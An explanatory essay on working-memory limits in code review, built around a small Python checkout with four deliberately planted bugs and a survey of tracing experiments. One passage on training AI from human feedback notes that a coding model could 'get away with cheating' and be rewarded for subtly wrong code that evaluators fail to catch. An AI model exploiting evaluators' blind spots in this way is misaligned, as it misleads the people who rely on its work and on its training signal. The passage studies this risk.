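# Working-memory limits in reading code, and the bugs that can only be seen by tracing across components

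## What it takes to see that code is wrong

In the research survey *Program Comprehension*, Siegmund notes that developers spend most of their working time understanding source code. Much of that reading ends in a judgment about whether the program works. The usual formal setting for this is code review, where a developer other than the author reads a proposed change (a "pull request" on many platforms) before anyone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer may run the program, but mostly reads the code and works out what a computer would do with it. Some errors are visible in a single line, but others show only when the reader considers that line together with one in another file, or imagines two customers triggering the same line at the same moment. Competent programmers miss errors of this second kind, and one explanation is that a person can keep only a few things in mind at once.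 Other explanations are that the reader didn't know something, didn't look, or was in a hurry.

### A checkout with four errors

Suppose an online shop has a checkout in three short Python files. Prices are in cents and weights in grams.

```python
# cart.py
class Cart:
    def __init__(self, owner):
        self.owner = owner
        self.items = []
        self.total = 0

    def add(self, item):
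        self.items.append(item)
        self.total += item.price

    def weight(self):
        return sum(i.weight for i in self.items)
```

```python
# pricing.py
def shipping(total, weight):
    if total > 5000:    # orders of 50.00 or more ship free
        return 0
    return 300 + weight // 10

def redeem(code):
    coupon = db.load(code)
    if coupon.used:
        return 0
    coupon.used = True
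    db.save(coupon)
    return coupon.value
```

```python
# checkout.py
def checkout(cart, code):
    cart.items = [i for i in cart.items if in_stock(i)]
    price = max(0, cart.total - redeem(code))
    charge(cart.owner, price + shipping(cart.weight(), price))
```

The `checkout` function drops sold-out items from the cart, subtracts the value of a coupon, adds shipping and charges the customer. A real shop would also have to handle declined cards and empty carts, but this example covers only four errors. Each error is easiest to follow with the other three fixed.

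Error (a), the wrong comparison, is in `if total > 5000`. According to the comment beside it, orders of 50.00 or more ship free. But `>` means strictly more, so a customer with an order of exactly 50.00 pays for shipping. The reader has to compare the rule with the symbol, and both are on the same line.

To see error (b), the swapped arguments, the reader has to look at two files. The call in `checkout.py`, `shipping(cart.weight(), price)`, puts the weight first, but the definition in `pricing.py`, `shipping(total, weight)`, puts it second. Python matches these arguments by position, so for a 1,200-gram parcel priced at 80.00, the function uses a price of 12.00 and a weight of eight kilos. The customer pays 11.00 for shipping that should have been free. Nothing crashes, and 11.00 is a believable charge. Each line is fine by itself, so the reader needs to know the order in the call, the order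 in the definition and the matching rule.

Error (c), the stale total, is a line that nobody wrote. A customer puts a 30.00 shirt and a 20.00 hat in the cart, the hat sells out, and the shop charges 50.00 for the shirt. To see this coming, a reader has to bring together four facts:

1. `total` is a stored number, which Python does not recompute from the items.
2. `add` is the only code that updates it.
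3. `checkout` replaces the list of items directly and leaves `total` alone.
4. The next line bases the charge on `cart.total`.

Because the second fact is a negative, a reader of a larger program could establish it only by searching all of the code. The neighbouring `weight` function does recompute its answer from the items, so the reader could easily assume that the total stays current too.

Error (d), the double redemption, needs two requests that arrive together with the same coupon code. Request A loads the coupon and finds it unused. Before A saves anything, request B loads it and finds it unused as well. Both save, and both customers get the discount. The facts are these:

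1. The server can run `redeem` for two requests at once.
2. Each `db.load` produces a separate copy of the coupon.
3. There is a gap between the check of `coupon.used` and the save.
4. Nothing elsewhere, such as a lock or a rule in the database, keeps a second request out of that gap.
5. At least one order of events puts both checks before either save.

An interleaving is one particular order in which the steps of concurrent requests take place, and a race condition is a bug whose result depends on which step happens first. The order just given is also a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of events on which the program fails. Ordinary use may never produce it. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017), a study of attacks on web applications, points out that low traffic hides many potential errors of this kind until an attacker tries to trigger them.

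### Holding a program in mind

A running program's state is all the information it currently holds: the values of variables, the stored data, and the point that execution has reached. After the first line of `checkout` has run for the customer with the hat, the state includes a list with one shirt in it and a total of 5,000. Tracing means working out the state by mentally executing the program, step by step, on a concrete input. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) distinguishes tracing from general comprehension, which concerns abstract relationships. "What will this customer pay?" is a tracing question, while "Does every customer pay for exactly the goods the shop sends?" is a comprehension question, the kind a reviewer's verdict depends on. A single counterexample found by tracing is enough to show that the answer to the second question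 is no. Comprehension also involves much besides tracing. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) describes it as detecting or inferring relations between the parts of a program.

Tracing is hard on memory because program state is, as Crichton and colleagues put it, intangible. A cook who loses track can look at the counter, but a reader of code has to keep the state in working memory, the short-lived store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. Working memory has room for only a few items, but an item can be a chunk, which is a group of things that long-term knowledge lets a person hold as one. Siegmund gives the example of a programmer who works through several functions, realises that together they sort database entries, and then thinks of them as a single unit. That unit can later join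 others, for inserting and deleting entries, in a bigger chunk that covers all changes to the database.

A schema is a remembered program pattern that lets a reader recognise code without executing it mentally. In `cart.py`, a total starts at zero and grows with each item, a pattern nearly every programmer knows. Experts fall back on tracing when the code resembles no pattern they have seen.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a particular person's mental resources, so it depends on the person as well as the task. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli illustrate this with mental addition in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Longer numbers make the task harder for everybody, but with the same effort an older student can do sums that a young child can't. Experience with code should help in a similar way, because it allows more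 efficient chunking.

The wrong comparison is a localized defect, which a reader can see by looking at one place in the code. The swapped arguments and the stale total are delocalized defects, which a reader can't see, or can't easily see, without combining knowledge of several places. In an experiment on working memory, Baum and colleagues planted both kinds in the code they gave to reviewers. One function had faulty boundary checks, and a call to it from another file had the "from" and "to" positions swapped. The double redemption doesn't fit the definition of a delocalized defect neatly. All seven lines of `redeem` are on the screen together, but the reader has to combine what the same few lines do at two different moments with what the database guarantees.

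The idea of delocalization goes back to Letovsky and Soloway's *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986). They filmed six professional programmers adding a "restore" command to a Fortran database program of about 300 lines. One of them, using the existing "delete" routine as a template, came to a line that added one to a count of changes. He wondered whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and copied the line. But the program used the count only to decide whether to write the database back to its file at the end of a session. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the count should have gone down. The line that showed this was in the main routine, which he wasn't looking at. The stale total is similar in that each piece looks sensible in its own file and the purpose that connects them is elsewhere. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*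 (2000), Dunsmore, Roper and Wood classed many of the hard-to-find defects in an inspection experiment as delocalized. They argued that object-oriented code, which divides a program into units such as `Cart`, probably makes the problem worse.

### Four reasons for a missed error

The Fortran programmer missed the error because he never checked his assumption, not because he ran out of working memory. Letovsky and Soloway thought programmers were most likely to trust an unchecked assumption when it is plausible, checking it seems like a lot of work, and little seems to depend on it. So missing a delocalized error isn't necessarily a failure of working memory.

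Imagine four reviewers who all approve the swapped arguments. Ana is new to Python and doesn't know that it matches arguments by position. Ben knows this but never opens `pricing.py`. Chen would open it, but she has eleven more pull requests to review before lunch. Dev reads both lines carefully but forgets the order in the definition by the time he returns to the call. The same approval can result from not knowing a needed fact, not looking, running out of time, or being unable to remember or search enough. An experimenter can try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time: supplying the fact, warning the reader that something is wrong, removing the deadline, or providing notes and tools so the reader doesn't have to do the remembering and searching unaided.

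Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether a warning helps reviewers find a security flaw. They asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines. For 80 of them, the change contained SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which text from a user goes straight into a database command. For the other 66, it contained a less familiar flaw, a quantity that the program never checked for negative values. On a first reading, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection and 14 of the 66 found the unchecked quantity. The experimenters then told people that the code contained a vulnerability, without giving its type or location, and another 20 found it. Those 20 evidently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it, though they also got a second pass over the code, so the extra time may also have helped.

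Sixty people never found the flaw in the code they were shown. When asked why, those shown the SQL injection mostly mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience. Those shown the unchecked quantity more often mentioned inattention, a focus on other aspects of the code, or having mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability. Everything needed to find either flaw was visible in the change, so people can miss bugs for reasons other than the limits of working memory.

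Time pressure is common, and it has grown. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Such shortfalls had become more frequent since the arrival of AI-assisted coding according to 47%, and less frequent according to 19%. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined records from a mid-sized company and found that pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled as developers took up AI tools. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

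Direct testimony about capacity is rarer. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own work. When asked why they had read only part of a change, one reviewer answered that "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". The reviewers said that chained events and parallel processing were among the things that are hard to review, and these roughly correspond to the stale total and the double redemption. Some read only selected parts of big changes, and one said he relied on the automated tests for really big ones. Limited capacity can thus lead reviewers to leave code unread, and anyone who later studies the review records will see only that they chose not to read it.

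The same reviewers can also miss bugs for several reasons. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to look for bugs that other contractors had planted in AI-written code. The reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per example and still missed many bugs. After reading the written reviews, the researchers blamed short reviews most, then missing domain knowledge, and then the difficulty of the bugs, which is the reason closest to working memory. This ranking is their judgement, not a measurement.

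### Reasoning depth, and what a reader already knows

Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps a person must work through, and facts they must hold in mind at once, to see that code is wrong. The wrong comparison requires almost none. The swapped-arguments bug spans different files but is still shallow, because a reader with both lines in view only has to compare them. The double redemption is deep although its code is compact, because the reader has to keep track of two copies of the coupon and two positions in the code, and advance them in an order that the text doesn't suggest. How much code the reader has to search is a separate burden. Checking that only `add` updates the total is simple, but in a program with a thousand files it requires a lot of time or a search tool.

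An error's depth varies with the reader, because knowledge enlarges chunks. A programmer who has met race conditions before may see "check, then save, with no lock" in `redeem` as a single familiar pattern, which reduces the five facts to perhaps two. Saying that an error escapes readers regardless of what they know therefore means little if taken literally, since someone who already knows about the bug will see it. A more useful meaning separates general knowledge from facts about the program at hand. Suppose a reader knows the language, the shop's rules and the usual ways such programs fail, and would answer correctly if asked about any one of the relevant facts. If that reader has the time, is looking for errors, and still doesn't put the facts together, missing knowledge is not the explanation.

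Schemas help less with this kind of miss because they compress patterns that recur across programs, and the way `checkout` changes the cart's list from outside the cart is peculiar to this shop. Siegmund recounts an experiment in which experienced programmers were as slow as beginners once the code broke the usual conventions. The line is still blurred in one case, since the person who wrote the shop may hold its peculiarities as chunks too. "Unable" always means unable without aids and in a realistic amount of time. With paper and a free afternoon, most programmers could trace any of the four errors.

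This matters for AI because people decide what happens to AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI-authored label by April 2026, while the share that any human reviewed had dropped from 89% to 68%. People's judgments have also been used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards answers that rate highly. McAleese and colleagues call the method fundamentally limited by people's capacity to evaluate output correctly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its completion model on which suggestions users accept or reject, and that model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses to the company's larger coding model into rewards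 and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. They argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating when real users judge its work than in a simulated test. That is plausible for errors that users notice. But if nobody notices the double redemption before the reward is counted, the faulty `redeem` gets the same reward as a correct one would. The training therefore depends heavily on the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that they accept as correct.

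## What theories of memory and reasoning predict about reading code

How often an evaluator accepts a wrong program depends partly on how much of the program they can keep in mind. Psychologists have been measuring these limits since the 1950s, mostly with tones, word lists, coloured squares and bar charts, which are far simpler than code. They agree that working memory is small, but not on what fills it. If the limit is on the number of items, a long function with many variables should be hard to read, but if it is on how many things a person can relate at once, a four-line function can be harder.

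### Seven items or four

The best-known figure for the span of immediate memory is about seven items, from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Miller compared this span with people's ability to identify tones. Listeners could distinguish about six tones, which is about 2.5 bits of information per judgement, and people could immediately repeat a list of about seven items. The limit on lists depended much more on the number of items than on the information in each, so Miller measured it in chunks. People can therefore hold more by recoding, which means packing more information into each chunk.

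Later researchers revised the number downward. According to Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Broadbent suggested in 1975 that seven was the combined output of two systems that each held three or four items. Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, estimates that the central store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. Much of the evidence comes from a task in which an experimenter briefly shows N coloured squares, blanks the screen, shows the squares again and asks whether a particular one has changed colour. If a person remembers k of the squares and guesses about the rest, the chance of catching a real change plus the chance of correctly reporting no change, minus one, equals k/N, because the guesses cancel out. Someone who sees eight squares, catches 80% of the changes and is right on 70% of the unchanged trials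 has a k of 8 × (0.8 + 0.7 − 1), or four.

Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, studied why some laboratories get estimates of four and others six or seven. Estimates rose when they left the squares on the screen for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, which suggests that people used the time to group or relabel them. A different task, in which people press a learned key for each feature of a figure, gave estimates one unit higher than the briefly shown squares. They think this is because following the procedure in the squares task uses one unit of capacity, which the usual count leaves out. Some other researchers doubt that there are fixed units, and think people spread attention over everything, with less precision for each thing.

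A code reader has minutes rather than milliseconds and knows plenty of patterns, which favours the higher figures. But she also has to remember what the language does on this line and what she was trying to find out. A reasonable guess is that she can hold about four independent values when reading unfamiliar code, but no argument should depend on the exact number. The size of the chunks also matters. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which recall got worse as lists got longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. One explanation is that some chunks break down into their components. A `Cart` with an owner, a list and a total may therefore take up more working memory than a single number, even for a reader who thinks of it as one thing.

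Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed students between two and eight words, one after another, each in its own frame on the screen. He then pointed to a frame and asked which word had been there. People made more mistakes on longer lists, but they mostly picked a word from the wrong frame and rarely one they hadn't just seen. Oberauer concludes that working memory's limit applies much more to bindings, the temporary links between items and their places, than to the items themselves. Variables in a program are bindings of this kind, so a reader who loses track should still remember the values 5,000 and 3,000 but be wrong about which one is the cart's total.

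### Relating items is harder than storing them

Halford and colleagues argue that counting stored items misses the main difficulty. They use a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. Readers already know the days of the week and can reread the question, so they have little to remember. The puzzle is hard because each part means little until the reader relates it to the others.

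They measure a task by the number of interacting variables a person must represent at once in its hardest step, using the easiest available strategy. Counting peas in a box takes many steps but is easy because each step involves few variables. A task quickly gets harder as more variables are added to a single relation. Suppose a program has four settings, each with three possible values. If the settings work as two separate pairs, there are 9 + 9 = 18 combinations to consider. If all four interact, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the number of links between settings rises from two to six.

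Halford and colleagues give a test for whether a relation can be split into smaller ones without losing information. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. It is enough to remember who plays what and which game is played where, because each game is played in only one place. If Mark also plays soccer at the school, combining the two lists produces John playing soccer at the school, which was not one of the facts, so the person, game and place have to be remembered together. A reviewer who checks two files separately runs the same risk, since a correct summary of each file can leave out the combination that fails.

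Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested the limit on 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this type of data. Participants saw bar charts of made-up data on everyday topics and had to complete a verbal description to match. One chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction. In a three-way interaction, another variable changes how much stronger the preference gets, and higher-order interactions add more variables in the same way. The experimenters kept the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as they could. For example, they compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, both with eight bars in total. Participants had about as much to read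 in both cases, but the three-way problem required them to relate more of it at once.

The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that people's accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and their confidence dropped as well. On a five-way interaction, they did no better than chance. One person said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". In an earlier survey, Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

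The experiment is good evidence that people can relate only a limited number of variables at once, because it held the amount of material roughly steady. It is weaker evidence that the limit is four. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable, so by its method a four-way interaction has five variables, while the 2005 paper counts four. People also have little practice with five-way interactions, and the charts left little room for splitting the problem into parts. Code usually leaves more room, because a reader can work out one function, write down the answer and go on to the next.

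Halford and colleagues describe three things an overloaded person can do, all familiar from reading code. The first is to chunk, which makes the relations inside the chunk temporarily unavailable. A driver who reads 60 km/h off a dial isn't thinking about distance and time, and a reviewer who thinks "`redeem` returns the discount" isn't thinking about what happens between the load and the save. The second is to split the task into steps, but planning the steps requires some grasp of how the parts relate, which the person may lack. The third is to fall back on a simpler version of the problem, as a code reviewer might by imagining a shop with one customer at a time. This gives mostly correct results, but wrong ones where the full interaction matters. Halford warned in the university's release that workers who do this may make the wrong decision because they have left something out.

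### Imagining the possibilities

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed a different account of why reasoning is hard. In his theory, people imagine the situations that fit what they know and check whether a conclusion holds in each, rather than applying rules of logic. Each imagined situation, called a mental model, takes up working memory, so errors should increase with the number of models a problem requires. For example, "Either the coupon is used or the cart is empty, but not both" allows two situations. Without "but not both", the sentence allows three, so it should be harder to reason about even though it is shorter.

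According to Halford and colleagues' summary of the theory, people also reduce the load on working memory by representing only what is true in each situation. Someone who hears that an unused coupon lowers the price pictures an unused coupon and a lower price, and leaves the other cases vague. Similarly, a person reading `checkout` would picture a cart with everything in stock, which the stale-total bug does not affect.

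The theory suggests that reviewers who overlook possibilities should wrongly accept more programs than they wrongly reject. One counterexample is enough to reject a program, but showing that it is correct requires checking every situation. A reader who imagines only three of eight situations, and finds that the program works in all three, is likely to approve it.

### What experts can hold, and when it fails

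Nobody could understand a large program within these limits if every line counted as a separate item. The standard demonstration of how knowledge helps comes from chess. In *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, Delaney (2018) describes how William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a beginner, a strong player and a master a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reproduce it. The master did far better than the others on positions from real games, but all three did about equally well on random arrangements. The master's advantage therefore depended on the arrangement making sense as chess.

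In *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold applied a theory of schemas to code. The theory would explain why experts lost their lead when code broke the usual conventions in the experiment that Siegmund recounts.

Experts can be interrupted and carry on, which chunks alone don't explain. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts learn to use long-term memory as an extension of working memory, which they called long-term working memory. An expert stores new information quickly by connecting it to things she already knows, and retrieves it later by recreating the same cues. Delaney notes that chess players lose little to most interruptions, though long and demanding ones have small effects. The skill is quite specific. A woman with no chess experience learned in 50 hours to memorise positions, but what she stored was no use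 for playing.

Altmann and John (1995), in *A Preliminary Model of Expert Programming*, found signs of this in an experienced programmer who was modifying a colleague's program. At one point she wondered aloud why a rule on her screen was testing for an "operator". Six minutes and three screenfuls of output later, something reminded her of it, and she scrolled back until she found it. In 80 minutes she made 17 such searches for text that had been out of sight for at least a minute. This is one person in one session, but it shows how long-term memory can help. She could remember that she had seen something relevant and roughly where. This required her to have looked at it before and to be reminded of it, so the same kind of memory can't help a reviewer who has never opened `cart.py`.

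Delaney describes the theory as a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes underspecified, which weakens any test of it on programmers. A supporter can credit long-term working memory when an expert succeeds and say she lacked the right cues when she fails. The main rival, template theory, holds that experts learn large patterns with slots for the parts that vary. A chess template might contain about a dozen pieces and leave others open. Template theory is more definite about how knowledge could do harm. Delaney cites experiments in which the patterns that masters recognised at the start of an analysis "trapped" their thinking. An expert reading code might similarly see a familiar pattern, fill in what usually goes with it and overlook the line that is different.

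Letovsky and Soloway explain why readers are especially likely to misunderstand code whose purpose depends on distant lines. They call a technique for achieving a purpose a plan, and one example is keeping a running total. When the lines of a plan are close together, a reader recognizes the key line, `Total = Total + New`, and uses it to interpret the others. When the lines are far apart, a reader who finds one could suspend judgement or look for the rest, but the programmers they filmed tended to guess from nearby code instead.

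One line in their Fortran program set a record pointer to zero after deleting a record. Four of the six programmers visibly reacted to it, some by scratching their heads. One of them traced the value forward through the code and found that the line stopped a shortcut in the search routine from reusing the deleted record. Another, more experienced programmer immediately reasoned that the pointer should be zero because the record was gone and the documentation gave zero as the value for "no such record". This explanation was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program did unnecessary searches as a result. The program also checked for an overfull database in two distant places. The check when creating records made the one when reading the file redundant, but each looked sensible where it was, and nobody noticed the redundancy.

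In the checkout, the missing update to the total belongs to a plan whose other lines are all in `cart.py`. The line in `checkout.py` that filters the list is a complete, familiar pattern, so nothing there prompts a reader to think about totals. Experts may also decide not to look further. Koenemann and Robertson (1991) found that expert programmers modifying a Pascal program tried to understand only the parts they considered relevant to the task. That saves a lot of effort, but a reader may need to know about the connection between the two files already to judge correctly what is relevant.

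### Counting the checkout

The four errors rank differently under these theories because each theory is based on a different count. Here is a rough count for a reader who knows Python but has never seen this shop.

| Error | Facts to combine | Most that must interact in one step | Where the reader must look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | 2 | 2 | one line |
| Swapped arguments | 3 | 2 | two files |
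| Stale total | 4 | 2 | every place that could change the items or the total |
| Double redemption | 5 | up to 5 | possible orders of events, and anything that could block them |

A reader can find the swapped arguments with a single comparison. Finding the stale total takes four facts, but the reader can combine them two at a time. The total is a stored number and only `add` changes it, so it changes only when `add` runs. `checkout` changes the list without running `add`, so the total may now be wrong. The charge uses the total, so it may be wrong too. Each conclusion replaces the facts that led to it, so the load on working memory doesn't build up.

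The double redemption is harder to hold in working memory. A reader tracing it has to keep track of the two copies of the coupon, the two positions in the code and the contents of the database. Those five values are at or beyond most estimates of capacity, and they interact, because what request B reads depends on how far request A has got. They are quite manageable on paper in a five-column table, and a reader who recognises the pattern has less to hold. These counts are estimates. Halford and colleagues say that a measure of complexity must match the mental process a person actually uses, and that experimenters have to investigate what that process is.

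A reader might also need to consider many situations, because a program with k independent yes-or-no branches has 2^k paths, which is 8 for three branches, 1,024 for ten and just over a million for twenty. With the other errors fixed, three such questions affect a checkout: whether someone has already used the coupon, whether it is worth more than the goods, and whether shipping is free. That would make eight paths, but the branches aren't independent. A used coupon is worth nothing, so it can't exceed the price of the goods, and a coupon that reduces the price to zero rules out free shipping, which leaves five paths. The reader has to reason about the program to rule out the other three, and people avoid most of the exponential growth in paths this way.

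The number of possible executions grows faster when steps run concurrently. If two threads take n steps each, their combined order has 2n positions. Each thread's own steps stay in sequence, so choosing which n positions belong to one thread fixes the whole order. The number of possible orders, or interleavings, is therefore "2n choose n", or (2n)! / (n! × n!). It is 252 for five steps each and 184,756 for ten. Tracing all 184,756 at one per minute, eight hours a day, would take a reader about 385 working days. Three threads of five steps each have 756,756 interleavings.

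Big numbers like these are easy to misread, as `redeem` shows. If each line is one step, a successful redemption takes five: load, check, mark as used, save, return. The steps of two successful redemptions could be interleaved in 252 orders. But a request that finds the coupon already used stops after three steps, so there are only 248 possible orders. In 240 of them, both customers get the discount. In the other eight, one request saves before the other loads, so only one customer does. The hard part of finding the bug is therefore thinking to mix the two requests, since almost any mixture will reveal it if traced correctly.

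The other errors also show that the number of failing cases is a poor guide to how hard an error is for a reader to find. The wrong comparison fails on only one of the 10,000 possible totals from 0.01 to 100.00, yet a reader can see the error without trying any of them. A cart of ten items has 1,024 combinations of in stock and sold out, and without a coupon the stale total gives a wrong charge in 1,023 of them. But a reader who pictures only the case where every item is in stock will approve the code.

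Holding a failing scenario in mind and finding it among many are therefore separate difficulties. If a reader is given the scenario ("two requests load the coupon before either saves") and still can't work out what happens, the difficulty is holding it; if she works it out at once but would never have thought of it, the difficulty is finding it. The stale total is easy to hold, but finding it can take a long search through the text. The double redemption is harder to hold, and finding it means searching through events that the text doesn't list. A bug that needs one particular order out of 184,756 could be hard both to hold and to find, unless the reader can reduce the orders to a few kinds, as with the eight safe ones above.

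The two difficulties also need different remedies. Notes help a reader keep track of relations, and a search tool helps find lines, but neither helps the reader think of the case where two customers arrive together, as knowledge of common failures does. The difficulties can also compound, because a reader needs a plan to search sensibly and may not be able to make one without holding enough of the relations in mind to see how the parts interact.

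### What would confirm or refute a depth limit

Experiments on programmers could check several consequences of these theories:

1. When readers lose track while tracing, they should mostly give a variable a value that belongs to another variable, and seldom a value that was never in the program.
2. Among errors that take equally long to locate, readers should miss more of those that require relating more facts at once. The number of lines should matter less.
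3. Experience should help a lot with conventional code and much less with peculiar code. On code that resembles a familiar pattern but departs from it, experts may be confidently wrong.
4. Readers should miss some delocalized defects even when they can answer a question about each relevant fact correctly.
5. Notes and diagrams should help most with errors that are hard to hold. Supplying the failing scenario should help most with errors that are hard to find.

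If working memory limits how many facts a reader can hold at once, performance should fall fairly steeply somewhere around three to five interacting facts. A gradual decline in a group's average wouldn't refute this, because people differ in capacity and chunk the same code differently. If a warning removed most of the misses, that would count against such a limit, since a warning adds no capacity. If readers with the code in front of them and no notes found deep errors as often as shallow ones, that would count against a depth limit, provided the experimenter had equalised knowledge, time and the amount of text to search. So would finding that people with larger working memories have no advantage on deep errors in particular, although a small study could easily miss a real advantage.

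The experimenter also has to count the facts and the likely chunks before seeing the results. Otherwise any success can be attributed to chunking and any failure to overload, and no result could count against the theory. Even then, a person who misses the double redemption may have been unable to follow two requests at once or may never have imagined a second customer, and the review will look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to describe the scenario and ask what the customers pay.

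## Laboratory experiments on tracing small programs

In a tracing experiment, people get a short program with its input and work out what it prints. They don't have to find an input that makes the program fail, so these experiments mainly test how well people can hold a program in mind. Still, someone who answers wrongly may have lost track of a value, made an arithmetic mistake or misunderstood the language.

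Crichton and colleagues ran four experiments of this type, each with 15 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants had to pass a short Python test but didn't have to be professional programmers. The instructions ruled out pen and paper, but the experimenters had to trust participants to comply because everyone took part online.

### Remembering and calculating values

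The first experiment tested memory alone. People saw ten lines such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then had to give the value of every variable. The values were single digits, and the names were either letters or common nouns such as "cave" and "tax". The questions came in random order because some people in a pilot had memorised the names and the digits as two separate lists.

On average, people got 6.5 out of ten right when the names were letters and 7.2 when they were nouns, a difference that could easily be chance. Lucky guesses raise both figures slightly. Someone who remembers six pairs and guesses the other four digits will get 0.4 more right on average. The differences between people were much bigger. Five of the 15 averaged nine or better with both kinds of name, so the test was too short to find their limit, and others must have scored far below seven.

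The second experiment added arithmetic. Each program had 11 lines, and each line defined a new variable, mostly by adding or subtracting earlier ones. A person would see `x = 3 + 4` and type 7, and the line would disappear before the next one appeared, perhaps `t = x - 1`. The first wrong answer ended the attempt. Crichton and colleagues excluded one person who usually failed on the first line, and the other 14 got to about line eight on average. From this they estimate a capacity of 5.9 variables, which is not significantly lower than the 6.5 for letters. They conclude that simple arithmetic doesn't reduce the number of variables a person can hold. But the two experiments tested memory in different ways, and each line tests only the variables it uses, so a person can reach line eight having already forgotten some of the others.

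Crichton and colleagues divided wrong answers into swaps and miscalculations. They counted an answer as a swap if mixing up two earlier variables would produce it, and any other wrong answer as a miscalculation. For example, suppose x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, and the next line calculates x − b, which is −6. Someone who types 1 has probably worked out x − t, using t's value in place of b's, so 1 counts as a swap, while −5 counts as a miscalculation. Of 101 errors, 53 were swaps and 48 were miscalculations. Swaps tended to come later, at a median of line 7, compared with line 3.5 for miscalculations.

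Oberauer's account of bindings predicts errors like these, in which people remember the values but attach them to the wrong names. But the method of counting makes errors more likely to be classed as swaps on later lines. On the first two lines there aren't yet two variables to mix up, so every error counts as a miscalculation. On line four, a person who replaces one of the two variables in a calculation with another from the program can get two different wrong answers. On line eight there are up to ten, and a subtraction error is fairly likely to match one of them by chance, so some of the 53 swaps are probably arithmetic errors. Crichton and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that supports the idea. People memorised an eight-step procedure for squaring two-digit numbers, and most of their errors came from using one intermediate result in place of another.

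### Two ways through the same program

Programmers can normally look back at earlier lines, and the third experiment allowed this. People had to find the value of the last variable in programs like this one:

```python
c = 9
y = 4
o = 6
s = c - y
b = o + s
k = 3
z = b - k
```

The software blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer, so the experimenters could record what each person read and when. Some people read linearly, from top to bottom, as a computer would. Others read on demand. They started at `z = b - k`, went to find `b`, saw that it needed `o` and `s`, and so on. People used the on-demand method in 55% of the trials. Crichton and colleagues excluded three people who got fewer than a fifth of the answers right. Of the remaining 12, nine used the same method at least 70% of the time.

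A linear reader has to remember values, while an on-demand reader has to remember the path that led her to the current variable, for example that she is working out `s` to get `b`, and `b` to get `z`. Crichton and colleagues treated a return to an earlier line as a sign of forgetting, and on-demand readers made 1.37 more returns per line than linear readers. One on-demand reader went from a line like `b = o + s` to the value of `o`, then had to look at `b` again before moving on to `s`.

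Based on memory theory, Crichton and colleagues expected on-demand readers to go back mostly to the calculations and linear readers mostly to the constants. On-demand readers did go back to the calculations more often, by 2.1 returns per line. By the paper's own figures, linear readers did too, by 0.63 returns per line, although Crichton and colleagues write as if their second prediction held. The distance between a variable's definition and its use made no significant difference to either group.

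Returning to a line isn't an error, since looking again takes only a moment and a sensible reader may prefer it to memorising. People also chose their own method, so the on-demand readers may have differed from the others in other ways. The safest conclusion is that on-demand readers rely more on the screen and would have more trouble than the others if they couldn't see the earlier code.

Of the four experiments, the fourth is the closest to reading code in several files. Each calculation was in its own function, and people could see only one function at a time, by clicking buttons arranged in random order. In 54% of the trials, people started somewhere other than the main function. Crichton and colleagues had expected most people to open functions as they needed them, since each function names the ones it uses. Instead, many people clicked through all the functions, remembered what they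 could and pieced the answer together at the end, which the experimenters found "somewhat bewildering".

This time the two methods led to similar numbers of returns. Linear reading may have lost its advantage because a person who opens functions in an arbitrary order may not yet have the values she needs. The comparison was also rougher, since anyone who first opened a function other than the main one counted as a linear reader, even if she then followed the calls from one function to the next. With only 14 people in the analysis, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

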